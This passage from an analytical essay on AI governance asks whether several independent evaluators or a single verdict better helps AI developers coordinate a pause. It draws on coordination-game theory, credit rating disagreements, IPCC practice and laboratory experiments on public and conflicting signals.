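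The paper's remedy is for the rival to be close to verifying the evidence itself. If B has a 90 per cent chance of exposing an exaggerated warning, a warning that survives its check raises its estimate to 87 per cent, even though B still thinks A would exaggerate as often as before. If the chance of exposure is 50 per cent, the estimate is 56 per cent. A developer that needs to be 67 per cent sure before acting would need to be able to catch about two in three exaggerations.

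Evidence detailed enough to let a rival check a company's warning may also show the rival how to build the system. An evaluator with staff inside both companies could check each company's warnings without revealing that company's methods to the other, and METR and its counterparts now have some of the access they would need. But if the company that issued the warning could redact the evaluator's findings, the rival would again have to guess what was missing.

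### Distorting what evaluators see

A company that opposes a response may try to influence the evidence. The economist Chris Edmond modelled a similar problem in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013), where a government secretly distorts the private information its citizens receive to make itself look harder to overthrow. The citizens know this, but can't tell exactly how much of what they see is distortion. Inostroza and Pavan's announcer, by contrast, commits to its rule in public.

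Edmond found that more sources of information make a government easier to overthrow, because it has to spend more on distorting them. This doesn't hold when controlling many sources costs little more than controlling one. Suppose a company would gain $3 million by misleading the evaluators, and misleading each one costs $1 million. The company would profit from misleading two evaluators but not five. But if all five rely on the same data from the company, it can mislead them all by distorting that data once. Five evaluators therefore protect the public better than one only if they gather at least some of their evidence separately.

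### When credit raters disagree

Credit rating agencies have published rival verdicts for a century. On 5 August 2011, Standard & Poor's lowered its rating of United States government debt from AAA to AA+ for the first time. Moody's and Fitch, working from the same public accounts, kept their top ratings. The Treasury said Standard & Poor's had made a $2 trillion error. The agency corrected its figures and went ahead with the downgrade, putting more emphasis on political deadlock over the debt.

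On the first trading day after Standard & Poor's downgraded US government bonds, US shares fell by more than 6 per cent, but investors bought the bonds. Worries about the euro were also driving markets, so the downgrade doesn't fully explain these moves. Still, a famous evaluator had issued a very public warning about the bonds, and investors did not avoid them.

Banks did not have to decide which agency to believe. American regulators announced at once that the downgrade would not change how much capital banks had to hold against the bonds. International banking rules also already specified that a bank should use the worse rating if two agencies disagree and the middle one if three disagree. Banks can therefore treat the same bond alike even when the agencies disagree.

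AI companies and governments could adopt such a rule for evaluators. Suppose three evaluators each fail 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

| Pause if a model fails with | Dangerous models paused | Safe models paused |
|---|---|---|
| at least one evaluator | 99% | 49% |
| at least two | 90% | 10% |
| all three | 51% | 1% |

A two-out-of-three rule does better on both counts than any single evaluator, but the advantage disappears if the evaluators always make the same mistakes. The rule also requires that developers cannot choose their evaluators after seeing the results. Bond issuers, for example, usually pay the agencies that rate them, and critics have long accused issuers of shopping around for the most favorable rating.

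### What two expert panels do with dissent

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, comes closest to issuing a single verdict on a disputed science. Its scientists write long reports, and government delegates approve the summary line by line. The scientists describe the strength of the evidence for a finding and the extent of expert agreement, then combine the two into a confidence level from very low to very high. IPCC procedures allow the reports to include differing scientific views, but most readers see only the summary.

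Publishing a single verdict can conceal the most worrying disagreements. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists did not understand it well enough to agree on a number. The summary mentioned the omission, but anyone who remembered only the range could have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

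The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, shows more of the disagreement. About 30 countries nominated experts to advise on the first full edition in January 2025, but the independent writers had the final say over the text. They reported that some experts thought people losing control of AI was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was a modest risk that deserved attention because of how severe it would be. The report does not recommend particular policies.

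The IPCC's approval process helps its summaries coordinate governments, because each government knows that the others have accepted every sentence, at least officially. No government has endorsed the AI report that way, so an official who finds it convincing still has to guess what other governments think of it. But line-by-line approval takes years of preparation and gives reluctant governments a chance to soften the text. A comparable process for AI would often produce reports on models that companies had already replaced.

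For audits of a single company, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a middle course. The company can correct mistakes in a draft, supply missing evidence and respond to the preliminary conclusions. The auditor then records the company's objections and, where appropriate, includes them in the final report, so that readers, including rival companies, can see what the company thought of the finding and how the auditor dealt with its objections.

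Some dissents published with a verdict weaken it more than others. An evaluator might write that a model is less dangerous than her colleagues believe but has still crossed the agreed line. Developers then learn about the uncertainty and can still expect one another to respond. But if she writes that the model has not crossed the line, each developer has to wonder which of its rivals will side with her.

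### One trigger, several reports

The best argument for publishing a single verdict is that developers who want to act together need to predict one another more than they need a perfect estimate of the danger. With a single verdict, each developer knows what the others have been told to do. With several, a reluctant developer can cite the most lenient one as a reason not to act, and a willing developer has to worry that its rivals will do so.

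The best argument for publishing several verdicts is that nobody can check a single one. If it is wrong, developers magnify the mistake, and they may have cut back the private tests that would have revealed it. Anyone who wants to prevent a response also needs to mislead or intimidate only one body. A joint slowdown based on a false alarm would make the next slowdown much harder to organize.

These arguments concern different things, so evaluators can partly satisfy both. They could gather evidence and publish their findings separately, including dissents, while a rule agreed beforehand combined those findings into one answer about whether to pause. For example, the rule might call for a pause if two of three evaluators failed the model. The evaluators could still disagree about the danger, but it would be clear whether two of them had failed the model.

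A voluntary rule would still have a weakness, as Inostroza and Pavan's analysis shows. If developers learn from the separate reports that the danger is moderate, each will respond only if it expects the others to. The trigger gives them a reason to expect this but doesn't guarantee it. A law requiring every developer to pause when two of three evaluators failed a model would remove this uncertainty, if developers expected the government to enforce it.

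## What do experiments on public and conflicting signals show?

In theory, a coordination game often has a single reasonable outcome when players have only private evidence, but can end in either of two when they all know the same facts. Economists have tested this by paying students to play such games. The students usually coordinated better than the theory predicts, and their behaviour was no harder to forecast when information was public.

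### Acting on private or public evidence

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, ran a version of Morris and Shin's currency game with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in groups of 15. In each of 160 decisions, a student chose between acting and a safe payoff of 20 or 50 points. Acting paid *Y* points if enough of the group acted and nothing otherwise. *Y* was a random number from 10 to 90, and the higher it was, the fewer students had to act. When *Y* was 50, five had to act in the easier version of the game and eight in the harder one. In some sessions everyone saw *Y*, while in the others each student saw only a private signal of it that could be off by up to 10 points.

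Most students soon adopted a cutoff and acted whenever the number they saw was above it. The table shows roughly how high *Y* had to be for the group to succeed.

| Safe payoff | Version | Predicted with private signals | Observed with private signals | Observed when everyone saw *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | easier | 32 | 29 | 27 |
| 20 | harder | 42 | 44 | 40 |
| 50 | easier | 61 | 53 | 52 |
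| 50 | harder | 66 | 55 | 53 |

The global-game prediction for students who all see *Y* is within three points of the prediction in the table. The groups therefore acted more readily than predicted in seven of the eight cases. When the safe payoff was 50, they acted almost as soon as success was worth more than playing safe.

When everyone saw *Y*, the theory allowed a group to settle on any cutoff from the safe payoff up to more than 70, so results could have varied widely between groups. But they varied about as much as with private signals. Within a group, a single value of *Y* nearly always separated success from failure when *Y* was public, but usually not when it was private. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), concludes that the groups' behaviour was about equally predictable with public and private signals.

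When the safe payoff was 20, groups that had already played with a safe payoff of 50 had a cutoff about 5 points lower than groups that started with 20. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that the groups that started with 50 trusted one another more, because they had already managed to act together in a game that needed fewer people. If so, AI developers that had kept a modest agreement, such as one on access for evaluators, might find it easier to join a more demanding one.

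### Clearer evidence makes people more optimistic about others

Szkup and Trevino varied the accuracy of private signals in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*. In their experiment, 202 New York University students played in pairs for 50 rounds. Acting cost 18 points. For any θ from 0 to 100, it paid θ if both players acted. The students knew before seeing a signal that θ would average about 50, with a standard deviation of 50.

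In theory, students with poor signals should rely on that average and act readily, because it is well above the cost. Students with accurate signals should have a cutoff close to the risk-dominant one of 36. In fact, the students with accurate signals acted more readily than those with poor signals.

| Standard deviation of the signal's error | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff | Observed cutoff when students also stated their beliefs |
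|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything from 18 to 100 | 22 | not tested |
| 1 | 35 | 28 | 19 |
| 10 | 28 | 40 | 29 |
| 20 | 19 | 36 | 41 |

When the students knew θ exactly, more than three quarters of them used a cutoff of 18, the best one for the pair. With very accurate signals, pairs earned an average of 34.5 points a round, compared with the 23.6 they would have earned by following the theory.

To find out why, Szkup and Trevino paid some of the students for accurate guesses about θ and about their partner's choice. The students' guesses about θ were close to what Bayes' rule gives, especially when signals were accurate. But students with accurate signals thought their partner more likely to act than the theory implied, and those with poor signals thought their partner less likely to act than it implied. Szkup and Trevino call these departures sentiments. Both groups were roughly right about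 how their partners behaved, so they had little reason to change their minds.

Izmalkov and Yildiz had used the same word for beliefs that come from different priors. The students in New York shared a prior about θ, but their expectations of each other still differed from what the theory predicts. If developers are like them, unclear evidence about a model would leave each developer unsure of the danger and more pessimistic about whether the others will respond. However, the students' evidence was unclear because their private signals were inaccurate, and they did not see two experts disagree.

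Real developers also differ in size and in what they stand to lose. In *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, Heinemann (2024) gave players different payoffs. The shortcut of treating every level of participation as equally likely predicted their choices better than the full global-game solution did.

### Do people overreact to public signals?

Morris and Shin warned that people who want to match one another will rely too heavily on a public report. Cornand and Heinemann (2010) tested this with 288 students in Strasbourg in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*. Each student in a pair saw a public and a private signal of equal accuracy, then chose a number. The payoff depended on how close the number was to the true state and to the partner's number, with weight *w* on the latter.

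Students gave the public signal more than half the weight when matching mattered, as Morris and Shin predicted, but less than the equilibrium weight. Their behaviour was closer to what economists call level-2 reasoning. A level-1 player weighs the signals only by their accuracy, which is equal here. A level-2 player assumes the partner is at level 1 and chooses the best response. When *w* is 0.5, the weight on the public signal is 0.5 at level 1, 0.625 at level 2 and 0.667 in equilibrium, where the reasoning continues indefinitely.

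The gap is wider when payoffs depend only on matching. Both students could then have earned the maximum every time by choosing the public number, but they still put some weight on their private signals, so their choices didn't match. Limited reasoning was part of the cause, but when Cornand and Heinemann asked students what their partners believed, the answers showed that students also underestimated how much the public signal revealed about those beliefs.

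Limited reasoning makes a bad public report less harmful. In the earlier example of developers choosing how long to delay a model, the roughest report raised their average squared error from 1 to 1.33. If they reason only to level 2, the same report lowers the error slightly, to 0.94. Cornand and Heinemann show that at level 2, a more precise public signal always helps in Morris and Shin's model.

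However, people also misjudge how accurate a signal is. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, had 108 participants in Lyon estimate the state and then choose a number close to both the state and the choices of the others in their group. The private signal could be off by up to 10. The table shows the average weight on the public signal in the 12 groups with *w* = 0.85.

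| Largest error of the public signal | Correct weight when estimating the state | Observed | Equilibrium weight when matching others | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Participants relied on the public signal more when they had to match others than when they only had to estimate the state, so they overreacted in Morris and Shin's sense. But they also trusted accurate public signals too little and rough ones too much, and this affected the results more than the wish to match did. Someone who always gave the roughest signal a weight of 0.61 would have an average squared error of about 55, compared with 33 for someone who ignored it. Morris and Shin's worry about a rough report is therefore still justified, mainly because people don't discount it enough.

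Participants were given these signals. Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) found in *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* that when people also have to decide which sources to study, they react less strongly to public ones than theory predicts, partly because they pay too little attention to them. A developer's executives may likewise read only the summary of an evaluator's report.

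### Two public signals about the same fact

In *Speculative Attack and Informational Structure*, Cornand (2004) ran the harder version of the currency game with 180 students in Lyon. Nobody saw *Y*. Half of the groups saw two public signals, each off by up to 10 points. In the other groups, each student saw one public signal and their own private signal.

Acting sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed over a wider range of *Y* with two public signals than with one public and one private signal. With two public signals, the range averaged 6.3 points when the safe payoff was 20 and 15.2 points when it was 50, compared with 3.5 and 7.7 points with one of each. Cornand thinks a single public signal gave the group an obvious number to focus on, whereas two could compete. The published version, *Speculative Attacks and Informational Structure*, also emphasizes that a single public signal made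 successful attacks less likely and more predictable.

This is weak evidence that a second public signal does harm. The difference in the width of the range was barely significant. All 15 students made the same choice in 57 per cent of cases with two public signals and 52 per cent with one, but that difference wasn't significant. Groups with two public signals also acted at lower values of *Y*.

A gap between the two signals helped these students narrow down *Y*, because they knew the largest possible error. Signals of 40 and 55 meant that *Y* had to be between 45 and 50, while two signals of 47 left anything from 37 to 57 possible. All 15 students made the same choice in only half of the 36 cases where the signals were identical. Nobody knows the largest error an AI evaluator can make, so a gap between two evaluators doesn't narrow down the truth in this way.

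### What happened when public signals conflicted

Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017), in *The Power of Sunspots*, removed the question of accuracy by using signals that carried no information. They had 288 students in Berlin play for 80 rounds, in changing pairs within groups of six. Each student chose a number from 0 to 100 and earned more the closer it was to their partner's. A pair earned the most by choosing the same number, whatever it was, but 50 was the safest choice because a partner's number could never be more than 50 away.

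Most groups also saw signals, each either 0 or 100. Students knew the signals did not affect their payoffs. In the table, a pair matched if the two numbers differed by at most one.

| Signals each student saw | Average distance of choices from 50 | Pairs that matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 92% |
| One public | 46.7 | 83% |
| One private, the same as the partner's 62.5% of the time | 2.5 | 85% |
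| One private, the same as the partner's 90.5% of the time | 17.3 | 65% |
| One public and one private | 31.6 | 55% |
| Two public | 30.5 | 89% |

With one public signal, all six groups learned to choose whatever number it showed, although nobody had told them to. With two public signals, all six groups learned to choose the average. Students chose 100 when both signals were 100, and 50 when one was 0 and the other 100. Their choices were on average 49.0 away from 50 when the signals agreed and 2.8 away when they conflicted. Conflicting public signals cancelled each other out, but pairs still matched about as often as with a single signal.

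This supports the theory that disagreement between evaluators doesn't prevent coordination if everyone sees the same reports and weighs them alike. But when the signals conflicted, the students coordinated on the number they would have chosen with no signal at all. Developers who treated a warning and an all-clear this way would probably continue as before, so the warning would not change their behaviour.

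Averaging was also unusually easy in this game. The signals were equally reliable, everyone knew it, and the average of 0 and 100 happened to be the safest choice. Developers deciding how many months to delay a model could settle on a number in the middle, but there may be no middle option if they have to decide whether to sign an agreement.

Groups had much more trouble coordinating when students received private signals as well as a public one. A student should ignore the private signal, because the partner can't see it, but only five of the 12 groups learned to follow the public signal. One settled on 50, and the others ended up between these two outcomes or never settled. Changing the public signal from 0 to 100 moved the average choice by 61 points, compared with 93 when it was the only signal. Changing the private signal moved the average choice by only 9 points. The private signals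 disrupted coordination mainly by weakening the public signal's effect on choices.

Fehr and colleagues also tested a nearly public signal, which reached each student with 90 per cent probability. Two of six groups learned to follow it, and the other four stayed at 50. In the groups that followed it, a student who received the signal could still have done a little better by moving towards 50. It may be hard to predict whether a particular group will respond to an announcement that most people but not everyone will hear.

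People will even pay for an announcement they know carries no information. In Heinemann and Moradi's *Sunspots in Global Games* (2018), students could buy a random message telling them which of two actions to choose. About a third of the groups came to follow it for some values of the state, which shouldn't happen in a standard global game. On average, students thought twice as many others were following the message as really were. A prominent evaluator could similarly influence developers who privately think little of its methods, if each overestimates how many others take it seriously.

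### Common knowledge and conflicting experts

Other experiments test whether people care about common knowledge itself. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, asked people to choose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a larger one that they would get only if the partner also chose to work together. In some versions, a messenger told people about the opportunity and what their partner knew of it. In another, a loudspeaker announced it to both. People were most willing to try working together after the loudspeaker announcement, even though both partners could also learn about the larger profit from messengers.

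Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game by Reducing Uncertainty*. People contributed more to a group project when it was common knowledge how much the project needed than when each knew it privately. They were also more certain about what the others would give, which seems to account for at least part of the effect. Both papers are about undisputed facts, so they are good evidence for publishing an agreed finding openly, but people might respond differently to two contradictory public messages.

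Psychologists have studied contradictory messages mostly in people who decide alone. Two experts might both put the chance of an accident between 40 and 60 per cent, or one might say 40 and the other 60. The average is the same in both cases, but Smithson (1999), in *Conflict Aversion*, found that people generally preferred vague experts who agreed over precise experts who disagreed, and considered the disagreeing experts less credible. The preference was strong when the possible outcome was good, but people were almost evenly split when it was bad, so the result may carry over only weakly to warnings about AI.

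Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) put a similar choice to American insurance professionals in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* The insurers set higher premiums when experts disagreed or agreed only on a range of probabilities than when they agreed on an exact probability. For floods and hurricanes, the insurers tended to charge more when experts disagreed than when they agreed on a range, but for house fires they tended to charge less. Expert disagreement about a catastrophe therefore made the insurers more cautious, but an insurer can raise its own price without waiting for anyone else to act.

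### From students to AI developers

The students in the coordination games typically earned between €14 and €30 for a session of an hour or two, and a wrong guess about a partner cost them little. A developer that slows down alone could lose a large part of its business. The theory can allow for this by raising the cost of acting, and the students did become more cautious when the safe payoff was higher. But the same people might be less optimistic about one another with billions of dollars at stake. Executives also answer to boards and investors, who would have to share that optimism.

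The students also had a lot of practice, since they made between 50 and 160 decisions in most of these games and soon found out what everyone else had done. In the Berlin experiment, the typical group with two public signals needed three or four rounds to start averaging them. The groups that learned to follow a public signal despite having private ones typically took 22 rounds. In the first round of that version, 43 per cent of students followed the public signal and 32 per cent chose 50. Developers facing their first serious warning would be much more like students in round one.

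In other ways, developers have an advantage. There are only a few leading ones, and Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairs reached the best outcome even in difficult conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 usually had to succeed at something easier first. Developers can also talk to one another and sign contracts, which the students could not. Governments deciding whether to join a treaty have all these advantages, though they are harder to punish if they break it.

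The most important difference between these coordination experiments and arguments about AI is that in the arguments, people read the same two reports and believe different ones. The experimenters told the students how accurate the signals were, or that they were meaningless, so everyone had the same reason to trust each one. In Barrett and Dannenberg's chip games, all the players also accepted the same range for the danger threshold.

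Researchers could run a better test by recruiting people who already trust different forecasters, on inflation for example. In groups of five, they would play a game in which acting pays only if inflation turns out high and at least three players act. Everyone would see both forecasts, which would agree in one version and disagree in another, with the same average in both. Some groups would consist of people who trust both forecasters equally, and others would be split over which forecaster they trust. The researchers would also ask each player how many of the others trust the more alarming forecaster, and in some split groups they would announce the true number before anyone chose whether to act.

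The theory predicts that disagreement between well-established forecasters will matter little in groups that trust both equally, but a good deal in split groups. It also predicts that announcing the split will help when at least three of the five members trust the alarming forecaster, and stop members from acting when only one or two do. Each group should play only once, since developers may not get a second try.
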